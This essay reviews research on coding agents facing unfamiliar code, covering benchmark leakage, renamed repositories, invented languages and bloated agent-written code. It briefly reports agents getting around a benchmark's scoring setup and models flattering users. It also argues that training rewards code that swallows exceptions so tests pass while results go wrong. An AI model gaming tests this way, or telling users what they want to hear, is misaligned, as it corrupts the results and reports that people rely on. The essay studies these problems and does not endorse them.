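The experiment is limited evidence about commercial agents. The largest model had 85 million weights, the language had 108 words, and the figure of 35 groups is specific to this world and training recipe. Results from other work on larger models, again as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues report them, are mixed. Jang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns, while Schmied and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning made agents less inclined to stick with the option that looked best so far.

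### Practised in training, or merely common?

By spring 2026 Karpathy was putting more weight on reinforcement learning. At a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia on 20 April, he said that "you fly" if your task lies in the circuits that reinforcement learning trained, and that "you struggle" outside the data distribution (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). The quotes come from a transcript he posted on his blog ten days later. A language model cleaned up the transcript, and Karpathy read it and found no glaring mistakes, but the wording may not be exactly what he said on stage.

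The circuits in that remark depend on which tasks a laboratory chose to practise with reinforcement learning, while the data distribution also includes everything the model read in pretraining. The summary's rough formula for where a model is strong multiplies these two factors by whether a task can be checked and how much money it is worth. A simpler explanation would leave out reinforcement learning and be that models do well on whatever is common in public code.

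Karpathy's examples don't settle the question. He attributed GPT-4's improvement at chess to the large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI added to its pretraining, which is an effect of frequency, not reinforcement learning. He also said that leading models, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, may recommend walking. This seems similar to the odds example, since walking is the usual answer for a 50-metre trip and only one clue, the reason for the trip, changes that answer.

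His example for reinforcement learning was microGPT, a project in which he tried to reduce the code for training a language model as far as possible. He kept prompting a model to simplify the code further, and it couldn't. He compared this to pulling teeth and said it felt like being "outside the RL circuits". But extremely short training programs are also rare in public code, so an explanation based on frequency would predict the same failure. His successes from October 2025 don't separate the two explanations either, because Rust is common online and a Rust tokenizer is also easy to check automatically.

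The accounts do make different predictions for code that is common but unpractised, or practised but rare.

| Kind of code | If practice in training matters most | If frequency in public code matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Common online, absent from scored training | Weak | Strong |
| Rare online, heavily used in scored training | Strong | Weak |

Some evidence suggests that how often patterns appear in public code doesn't fully explain why models fall back on them. Karpathy dates a sharp improvement in agents to December 2025, two months after nanochat's release. Public code cannot have changed much in that time, so the improvement presumably came from something the labs or the makers of the agents did. That could have been reinforcement learning, but labs can also enlarge a model or add data to its pretraining, as with chess, and the harness around the model may have improved.

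Models also differ in how much they depend on familiar text. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 coding benchmarks. They altered the prompts in steps too small to change a person's answer and measured the largest drop in quality from one step to the next. StarCoder's drop reached 0.8 on a set of programming exercises, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Both models were trained on large collections of public code, so other differences in their design or training must account for part of the gap. The measure is imperfect, since a large drop can also mean that a model never understood the problem.

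A comparison by Ashik and colleagues weakly favours frequency as an explanation. It set DeepSeek-Coder models, trained mainly on code, against DeepSeek-R1 models that had learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. When the models were given documentation for a function that was new to them, 77% to 78% of the DeepSeek-Coder examples that used the function ran, against 38% to 47% of the R1 examples. The evidence is weak because the three larger R1 models caught up or nearly did once the prompt asked for a self-check, and because the R1 models had imitated a model trained with reinforcement learning rather than going through that training themselves.

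The puzzle experiment suggests that the two accounts are more closely related than they seem. How often an action appeared in pretraining largely determined whether it ever succeeded during reinforcement learning, and enough extra practice then overcame its rarity. In that case, neither frequency nor coverage alone would predict an agent's behaviour on a design like nanochat's. A better predictor would be how often the model, before reinforcement learning, produced a solution of that kind and got credit for it.

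Outsiders can't test whether Claude and Codex fall back on common patterns because of their pretraining text or their practice tasks, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither. In principle, researchers could run the test on an open model. They could count how often each way of averaging gradients appears in the published training data, then place the model in repositories that use each one and record what it writes, before and after reinforcement learning. If frequency explains the habit, the model should make more errors with rarer patterns at both stages. If practice explains it, then among equally common patterns the model should improve most on the kinds of task it practised. Researchers could also add scored exercises with one rare design and test the model on other rare designs, to see whether it had learned only that design or had learned to follow the repository in general.

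Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from several stages of its training. After one failure, the model was less likely to switch tools when the rule was familiar from pretraining, and later stages of training made it more likely to switch. But it couldn't play whole games reliably, so they couldn't run reinforcement learning on it or count its successes.

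## Tests of agents on code made unfamiliar

Karpathy had no conventional version of nanochat to compare with his own, but other researchers have made such comparisons on other projects. They take programming tasks that agents can often do, change how the code looks without changing what it does, and run the agents again.

Most of these experiments start from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The agent edits the code, and a program then runs tests that failed before the original fix, known as the gold patch, and passed after it.

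### A benchmark the models had seen

SWE-bench Verified's bug reports and gold patches are public, so a model may have read the answers during pretraining. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason to abandon the benchmark. Every leading model the company tested could reproduce the gold patch, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some tasks. The company also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions.

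Chen and colleagues measured leakage more directly. They split each bug report into pieces and showed them one at a time, from broad to specific, to a model that had no access to the code. After each piece, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained anything about the task that the prompt had not included. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

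Models also remember file locations. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the correct file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. An agent that remembers the paths can skip much of the searching it would have to do in a project like nanochat.

### Renaming the repository

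In September 2026 Chen and colleagues published SchrodingerRepo, software that removes this head start by changing a task in four ways. One language model paraphrases the bug report, and another checks that no requirement has disappeared. The software replaces the project's own names, so Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, for example. It also shuffles the functions and classes in a file into a random order that satisfies constraints such as a base class coming before the classes built on it. Finally, a language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

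The results would mean little if these changes altered the task. The renaming affects only what the agent sees, and the project on disk keeps its real names. For the reordering and rewriting, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the working parts still worked and the bug was still there, since a rewrite could fix the bug by accident. People also compared 100 random tasks from each kind of change with the originals and confirmed that they described the same problem and gave equivalent information.

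The researchers ran each model on three differently altered versions of every task and averaged the results. All the models used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that gives a model a command line and, in this study, up to 250 actions.

| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | not run |
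| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | not run |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | not run |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | not run |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

With all four changes, pass rates fell by 14.4 percentage points for Gemini and by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the other three models. Gemini's figure probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark, because the researchers ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline, and for DeepSeek it lowered the pass rate as much alone as all four changes did together. The effects of reordering and rewriting may look mild partly because the researchers applied those changes only to the files or passages that the gold patch touches, while they applied the new names across the whole project.

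The agents also did much more work. DeepSeek went from 46 to 100 actions per task, and from about 1.0 million to 3.7 million input tokens. For both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini, more than 80% of the extra actions went on finding and understanding code, and the rest on editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini explored mostly by searching and reading. DeepSeek used 31% of its extra actions to run small pieces of code and see what they did, against 4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and it lost a smaller share of its successes (8% against 24%). Chen and colleagues conclude that agents which explore more cope better with unfamiliar code, though they base this on only two models.

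One of the tasks shows where the effort goes. Django, a framework for building websites, generates a method called `get_status_display()` for a field called `status` that has a fixed list of options. The method returns the option's readable label. A user had written their own version of such a method, and Django kept overwriting it. The fix is to check whether the method already exists:

```python
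# simplified: the bug is that this line runs unconditionally
setattr(cls, "get_%s_display" % name, generated_method)

# the fix
if not hasattr(cls, "get_%s_display" % name):
    setattr(cls, "get_%s_display" % name, generated_method)
```

In the original project, the agent searched Django's database folder for the method's name, immediately found the two relevant files and finished in 37 actions. In the altered project, the method was called `render_%s_label` and the folder `storage_engine/object_models`. The agent listed directories, searched the source and the tests, and found the right line, then read configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug to make sure. It used 217 of the 250 actions allowed and submitted the same patch as before.

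### Are the altered tasks simply harder?

LedgerSuite is a worse name than QuerySet for a class that queries a database, and a misleading name would slow down any reader. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a control on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini came out, which the model could not have memorized. The model solved 17.27% of them both in their original form and with all four changes. With the changes, it took 8% more actions and used 22% more input tokens, compared with increases of 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve.

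The equal pass rates are weaker evidence than they look. A rate of 17.27% is 19 of 110 tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15. If the runs were independent, chance alone would move the count by about four either way. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces that noise, but a real loss could still have gone unnoticed. When a model solves so few tasks, they are also likely to be the easy ones, where odd names matter least. The costs are better evidence because they are averaged over all 110 tasks, and they rose far less than on the old tasks.

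The control also doesn't show what the agents were remembering. The tasks were new, but a model could still know a project from its older code. Chen and colleagues noticed that costs rose more in popular, long-established projects, which suggests that such knowledge matters too. An older comparison gives a rough idea of how much. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 19.25% of fresh tasks, but the same setup solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified. Among the fresh tasks, the best agent solved 22.96% of those from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects had less than a third as much code on average. For the agents of 2025, then, new tasks seem to have lowered scores far more than new projects did. Some of the gap between the fresh tasks and SWE-bench Verified may come from a difference in difficulty, because people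 had screened the Verified tasks for clarity.

If much of the fall in the September study comes from agents losing answers they had memorized, it is better evidence of inflated benchmark scores than of how agents handle unfamiliar code. nanochat was new in October 2025 and had no published fixes to memorize, so it resembles the 110 new tasks more than it resembles Django. On the new tasks, strange names made the agent work somewhat harder but didn't measurably lower its success.

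None of the four models was leading by September 2026. GPT 5.1 dated from 2025, and the other three were small or fast versions. The effect also appeared when agents answered questions about code. On 144 questions about three projects, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score fell by only half a point, but it took 43% more actions.

### Hiding the structure

nanochat's names were conventional. The difficulty for an agent was that the training script made sense only after it had read the optimizer in another file. SWE-bench Verified rarely tests this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, counted the files that GPT-5 opened in the tasks it solved. In 54% of them it opened one file, and in 88% no more than three.

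They then rearranged the projects so that the agent had to read more widely. Imports went through a chain of four intermediate files, and constants moved into separate JSON files. They renamed the file containing the bug, put a folder with its old name in its place to pass imports along, and added decoy files that looked almost the same. In a simplified example with invented names, the first two changes look like this:

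```python
# original
import re
MAX_DEPTH = 5

# altered
from proxy_a import re            # proxy_a gets it from proxy_b, and so on
MAX_DEPTH = values["limit_2"]     # loaded from dependency_1.json
```

The researchers checked that each altered project still passed its old tests and that the gold patch still fixed the bug. Across eight models, the average pass rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop in pass rate, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 had the largest, from 38.4% to 18.2%.

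Li and colleagues also turned the rearrangements into tasks. An agent had to restore a missing link in an import chain, pick out the real file among the decoys, or put back missing labels in a JSON file. Across these tasks and bugs whose gold patch spans several files, the average success rate was 25.3%. The researchers compared this with the original 66.8%, but most of the new tasks don't involve fixing a bug. The multi-file bugs allow a fairer comparison. By my calculation from the published scores, the average success rate on them fell from about 35% to 18%.

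After the projects were altered, agents that had read a file were more likely to read another and less likely to start editing. The researchers suspected that the agents had the information but had not worked out how it fitted together. To test this, they added a general description of the rearrangements to the prompt, without saying which files the task involved. GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11% to 82%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate at identifying the real file rose from 60% to 85%. Having one agent summarize the structure and another use the summary to do the task also helped all four models they tried it on. An agent working on nanochat might similarly have needed only a sentence about where the averaging happens.

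Decoy files and four-step imports would slow people down too, and the main results don't include human programmers or tasks newer than the models. So the fall from 66.8% to 49.8% reflects both the loss of familiar cues and a real increase in difficulty, and how much each contributed is unknown.

### Variable names in older models

In an April 2026 study of memorization, Djiré and colleagues tested the effect of small changes to single prompts. For tasks that start from code, they replaced variable names with random ones, a few more at each of five steps. For tasks that start from a written description, they paraphrased the description more and more heavily. They defined sensitivity as the largest drop in quality between consecutive steps, so scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35 would give 0.45. A sudden drop is meant to indicate memorization, because quality should decline gradually if the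 model understands the task.

Some of the benchmarks most suspected of leaking were among the least sensitive. Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from Java projects that researchers have used since 2014, had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, while other bug-fixing benchmarks scored 0.5 to 0.8. CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, stayed below 0.1. These low scores could mean that the models had learned to handle such code in general, but the researchers suggest that a model may have seen a famous example so often, in so many copies, that it still remembers the answer after small changes. Sensitivity can also be low because a model that does badly on the original prompt has little room to get worse.

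StarCoder provides a partial check of the method because its training data, as listed in the study, included two of the study's benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest. StarCoder's sensitivity was far higher on APPS than on the other benchmarks, so the method detected one known case of exposure and apparently missed the other. The eight models tested had 7 to 33 billion weights, were much weaker than current agents, and could not search a project or run code. I would rely on this study much less than on the two studies of agents.

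### Rare and invented languages

Rare languages make code unfamiliar in ways that renaming cannot. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or finding the longest increasing subsequence, in five languages that people invented as puzzles or jokes. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged Python, but only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, two of the invented languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the invented languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and five attempts with error messages in between.

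That was in March 2026, and by June the result had reversed for the strongest models. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems in four of the languages to full coding agents. These agents could run code without limit, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had solved no Whitespace problems in March and now solved all 80.

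| Model | SWE-bench Verified, makers' figures | Average over four invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest setting) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

Models with nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified score very differently here. The table also gives reason for caution about the September study, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the original SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its maker reports 73.0%, so the harness and settings can affect scores more than the changes to the code did.

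The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a row of memory cells and add or subtract 1, and it has no variables. The agents wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck. This invented example reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the result:

```python
program = ",>,<[->+<]>."      # written directly

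a, b = 0, 1                   # the same program, built by helper functions
program = read(a) + read(b) + add_into(a, b) + show(b)
```

On one problem Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When the researchers forbade generators, Opus solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones, so the agents needed some language they knew well.

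Weaker agents gained little from a description of the strategy. With written advice to build a generator, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same as without it. With a small library of working helper functions, but no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 in every condition.

The invented languages are also hard by design, so a person would struggle with them too, and low scores don't isolate the effect of rarity. Languages meant for real work test that effect better. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), four models often did about as well in less common languages such as Lua and Julia as in Python and Java, but far worse in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that very little code exists in them. Similarity to a well-known language helped on trivial tasks. The models had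 no documentation or tools. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that consults the documentation of Cangjie, another new language, and checks its guesses by running code. It did much better than models that had been trained on Cangjie or given retrieved passages of the documentation, but the test covered only one language, which is well documented.

For current agents, unfamiliar code may increase token use more than it reduces success. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) tested agents built on five models in four languages and found that they could use far more tokens in the less common ones. The agents used some of those tokens struggling with the syntax and some writing a Python version first and translating it. The problems were short and self-contained, so the pattern may differ in a large project.

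### Private code

Models are unlikely to have trained on private projects, so testing on these projects avoids leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 1,865 tasks. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 come from other projects and stay hidden so that the researchers can later check whether models have been tuned to the public set.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended this benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had fixed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, because some test results didn't match whether a solution was correct and because agents could get around the scoring setup. The strongest systems now solve almost all the remaining tasks. The new procedure stops agents from looking up fixes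 during the test, but the models may still have memorized them in training.

Agents don't always rely on memorization to solve tasks on public code. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the gold patches for refactoring and test-writing tasks, and found too little overlap for the agents to have recalled the patches word for word. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the models had never seen the tasks.

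Companies can build tests from their own work. *REAP* (2026) describes software that turns developers' real sessions with a coding assistant into tasks. Most of the tasks are in Hack, a language Meta derived from PHP, which few other organisations use. Meta's build system changes so quickly that old tasks stop working, so the software has to keep producing new ones. The drawback of such benchmarks is secrecy. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) criticises CursorBench, which the maker of the Cursor code editor builds from its users' sessions, because outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check whether they were selected to favour Cursor's own agent.

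Private code isn't necessarily unusual. A startup's web service may use the same framework and layout as thousands of public ones, and then the usual pattern is the right one. A high score on private code shows that an agent can work on projects it hasn't seen before, but not that it will follow an unusual design.

### Which kinds of unfamiliar code the tests reach

Most of these experiments make ordinary code look unfamiliar by renaming or reordering it. nanochat was close to the opposite, since its training script kept the familiar `ddp` names but its design was unusual. An agent could do well on LedgerSuite and still add the wrapper that Karpathy didn't want to nanochat.

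The rewritten code in the September study and the rerouted imports in the May study come closer to an unusual design, but software made those changes for no design reason. An agent that fixed the bug and also restored the direct imports would pass the tests and arguably improve the project, whereas in nanochat, restoring the usual arrangement was the mistake.

None of the tests contains a new idea of the kind that Muon was in 2024. Even the Brainfuck problems are textbook exercises, though tests on research code come closer. The invented languages do show why passing tests is the wrong measure for Karpathy's complaint. The strongest agents got full marks by moving an unfamiliar job into a language they knew, but someone who wanted a Brainfuck program to read and teach from would have received 24,500 bytes of machine output.

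## Needless complexity in agent-written code

Agents also write unnecessary code in ordinary languages. Karpathy complained in October 2025 that agents were bloating nanochat, and programmers report the same problem in web services and database code. Some of the extra code is only a matter of style, but some of it changes what the program does, which in research code can change a result.

### What the extra code looks like

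In Python, an exception is an error that stops the program unless code catches it. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a LessWrong forum post, describes models that write code to catch exceptions that should have stopped the program. In its example, a function reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. If the query had the wrong table name, the function would return 0 every time, and testers might not notice. If the number is the price of an item in a shop, the mistake could be expensive.

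In research code the same habit can produce a false finding. This invented example marks a model's answers to maths problems:

```python
# stops at the first answer it can't read
correct += float(answer) == target

# what an agent might write
try:
    correct += float(answer) == target
except ValueError:
    pass    # counts the answer as wrong
```

Python can't convert the text "1,234" to a number because of the comma. Suppose two models each solve 600 of 1,000 problems, 150 of each model's correct answers are above 999, and only the second model writes commas in them. An evaluation script that doesn't catch the error stops at the second model's first comma and prints the text it couldn't convert, and the fix takes a minute. A script that catches the error and marks the answer wrong runs to the end and reports 60% for the first model and 45% for the second. If the models differ by one change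 to the training data, a researcher would conclude that the change made the model worse. An evaluation does need some rule for answers that aren't numbers, since small models write plenty of them, but it should count them separately so that the 150 unreadable answers show up in the output.

Another form is the abstraction with only one use. Here an agent has built a class to choose between schedules for the step size, in a project that has one schedule:

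```python
# needless
class ScheduleFactory:
    def create(self, kind, lr, steps):
        if kind == "linear":
            return LinearSchedule(lr, steps)
        raise ValueError(kind)

# enough
lr_now = lr * (1 - step / steps)
```

Agents also write helper functions that the project already has. Two copies can drift apart when somebody fixes a bug in only one of them, and they may differ from the start:

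```python
# common.py, already in the project
def mean_loss(losses):
    return sum(losses) / len(losses)

# eval.py, added by the agent instead of importing mean_loss
def average_loss(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values) if values else 0.0
```

If the evaluation data fails to load and the list is empty, the original crashes, but the copy returns a loss of 0.0, which would mean perfect prediction.

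Dead code is code that nothing runs any more. It often appears when an agent writes a replacement and leaves the original in place:

```python
# after the agent's change
def load_batch(path): ...       # nothing calls this now
def load_batch_v2(path): ...

# after a tidy change
def load_batch(path): ...       # the new version
```

Finally, an agent may change things that nobody asked it to change. Suppose the request was to halve the step size:

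```python
lr = 0.02              # diverges above 0.03     (before)
lr = 0.01              # diverges above 0.03     (what the user asked for)
learning_rate = 0.01   #                         (what the agent wrote)
```

The new name breaks any other line that uses `lr`. A test would catch that error but not the loss of the comment, which may record a failed run.

### Karpathy's notes of January 2026

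On 26 January 2026, three months after he released nanochat, Karpathy published notes on working mainly with agents. In a Hacker News thread that bigwheels (2026) started that day, one commenter copied the section on the agents' mistakes. Karpathy wrote that these had shifted from simple syntax errors to subtle conceptual ones, like those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", and that the most common kind was a wrong assumption that the agent never checked. He also listed most of the habits above: overcomplicated code, bloated abstractions, dead code, and changes to comments and code unrelated to the task.

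He said an agent would build something inefficient and brittle over 1,000 lines. When he asked whether it could do something simpler, it would agree and immediately cut the code to 100 lines. A few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md hadn't fixed this. He still called the tools "a net huge improvement" and said he could hardly imagine going back to manual coding. At the time he kept a few Claude Code sessions open beside an editor, where he read and edited the code by hand.

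The cut from 1,000 lines to 100 suggests that the model could have written the short version from the start, and that something other than ability led it to write the long one first. The cut also depended on Karpathy, because a user who didn't know that a 100-line version was possible would have had no reason to ask for it. The model's ready agreement is weaker evidence that the long version was wrong, because Karpathy calls the models too sycophantic in the same notes, and a sycophantic model might also agree to remove code that the program needed.

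Karpathy still held this view at the Sequoia conference in April. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a blog post about his talk there, quotes him as saying that agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". He said the code worked but was bloated, full of copied passages and brittle abstractions, and "really gross".

### Maintainers' verdicts

The best test of whether code is acceptable is probably to ask the people who would maintain it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 patches written by AI models for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The patches were for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the main analysis counted a patch as acceptable only if it also passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model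 had written a patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

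Needless complexity accounts for only part of that gap. Reviewers could reject a patch for poor code quality, which included verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards, but also for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug. The models also had one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their code after getting comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

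### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked whole projects over many months. It compared changes in 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the Cursor projects added the file between August 2024 and March 2025. If complexity rose from 100 to 170 in a project that adopted Cursor, and the similar projects suggested it would otherwise have reached 120, the method would attribute the increase from 120 to 170, about 42%, to Cursor.

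The results were close to that. Complexity, measured by a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 41.6%, and warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30.3%. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be chance. The projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain in speed had disappeared after two months.

Most of the extra complexity came with extra code. In a second model, which also accounts for each project's size, pace and earlier complexity, adopting Cursor increases complexity by only about 9%. He et al. conclude that agents mostly speed up a growth in complexity that also happens in projects written by hand, though the code itself is somewhat more complex too. They couldn't see how heavily each project used Cursor, but the effects on quality were larger where the people who edited Cursor's configuration had written at least 80%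 of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused those effects.

### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions, which neither study does. It has 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, and later stages add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The agent sees a description of what the program must do but never the tests, and it chooses the internal design. Each stage starts a new session with the code from the previous stage but no record of the earlier conversation.

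The researchers scored the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one more than the number of branches and loops in a function. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

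Erosion is the share of the total weight that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has a main function with complexity 16 and 25 lines, which weighs 80, and four small functions with complexity 5 and 16 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 80/160, or 0.5. If a new feature adds 20 branches and 39 lines to the main function, that function's weight rises to 36 × √64 = 288 and erosion rises to 0.78. If the same 20 branches go into five more small functions, erosion falls to 0.31.

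Agents usually took the first course. Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function in the first stage of one problem, and by the eighth it had 240 lines. The early version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The later one read seven options by hand, with the same pair of branches for each:

```python
# simplified; the same four lines follow for every option
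if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
```

For comparison, the researchers scored 473 Python projects from GitHub. They also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid several of the habits above, including abnormal try-catch blocks, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. Lower scores are better in both columns, and each value is an average over all stages.

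| Author of the code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid these habits | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 473 GitHub projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The comparison with GitHub is rough. The researchers report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step added a whole new feature, while each GitHub step was one of up to 30 commits picked at random from a project's history. A high verbosity score also isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.451, about as high as the agents' code, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

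### Whether newer models improved

Scores for needless complexity fell a lot between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 but rose slightly between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The rise may be noise, since scores varied widely from one problem to another, but the fall is probably too large to be noise.

METR's reviews covered earlier models and gave a different ranking. Maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from August and September 2025, so they are close to whatever Karpathy was using for nanochat. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that models don't necessarily write tidier code as they get better at passing tests. Neither covers a model newer than GPT-5.5.

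The prompt worked better than Karpathy's experience with CLAUDE.md would suggest, though he had tried only a few simple instructions in a different tool. It brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the GitHub average and its verbosity close to that average. However, it only lowered the starting levels, and the code still got worse from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests telling the model to review its finished changes and rewrite the offending parts, because they found that models often can't follow every instruction at once but can spot their own lapses afterwards. Karpathy's request for a simpler version worked in much the same way.

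### Why agents write it

One explanation is that most public code is production code. Published libraries and web services have to handle input from strangers, so they contain many checks, options and log messages, and a model trained on them would tend to add the same things to a 50-line experiment. The GitHub comparison suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because a model that only reproduced typical public code should be about as verbose as that code, and most of the agents' code was more than twice as verbose. However, the 473 projects in the comparison were all maintained, and pretraining also includes tutorials and abandoned scripts, so they may not be typical of the training data. Counting exception handlers in both kinds of code would be a more direct test, but nobody has published such a count.

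A second explanation is reinforcement learning. A few days before releasing nanochat, Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that he didn't know what labs were doing to models during it, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". He asked, half-jokingly, for models to get better rewards when they hit exceptions. The LessWrong post makes the same argument at more length, and He et al. also suggest that training prioritizes passing tests over readable code.

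To see how this could happen, take some invented numbers and suppose that half of a model's attempts at an exercise catch exceptions and half don't. One in ten attempts without a handler crashes on some minor input, and a handler would let half of those pass because the tests never check the value it returns. Attempts with a handler then score 0.95 on average, and the others score 0.90. Training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average of 0.925, so it makes the handler slightly more likely each time, and over many exercises it could become a habit. A penalty of 0.01 per line wouldn't prevent this, since a four-line handler would lose 0.04 and gain 0.05. A penalty of 0.02 per line would, but it would also discourage handlers that users need.

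This remains a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it is indirect. All the laboratories can train on much the same public code, so something else must explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and later training is an obvious candidate. The tools may also have contributed, since the GPT models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* argues that nothing prevents laboratories from training for taste and that they just haven't done it yet. Given the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI may have begun to, though a change made for another reason could have had the same effect.

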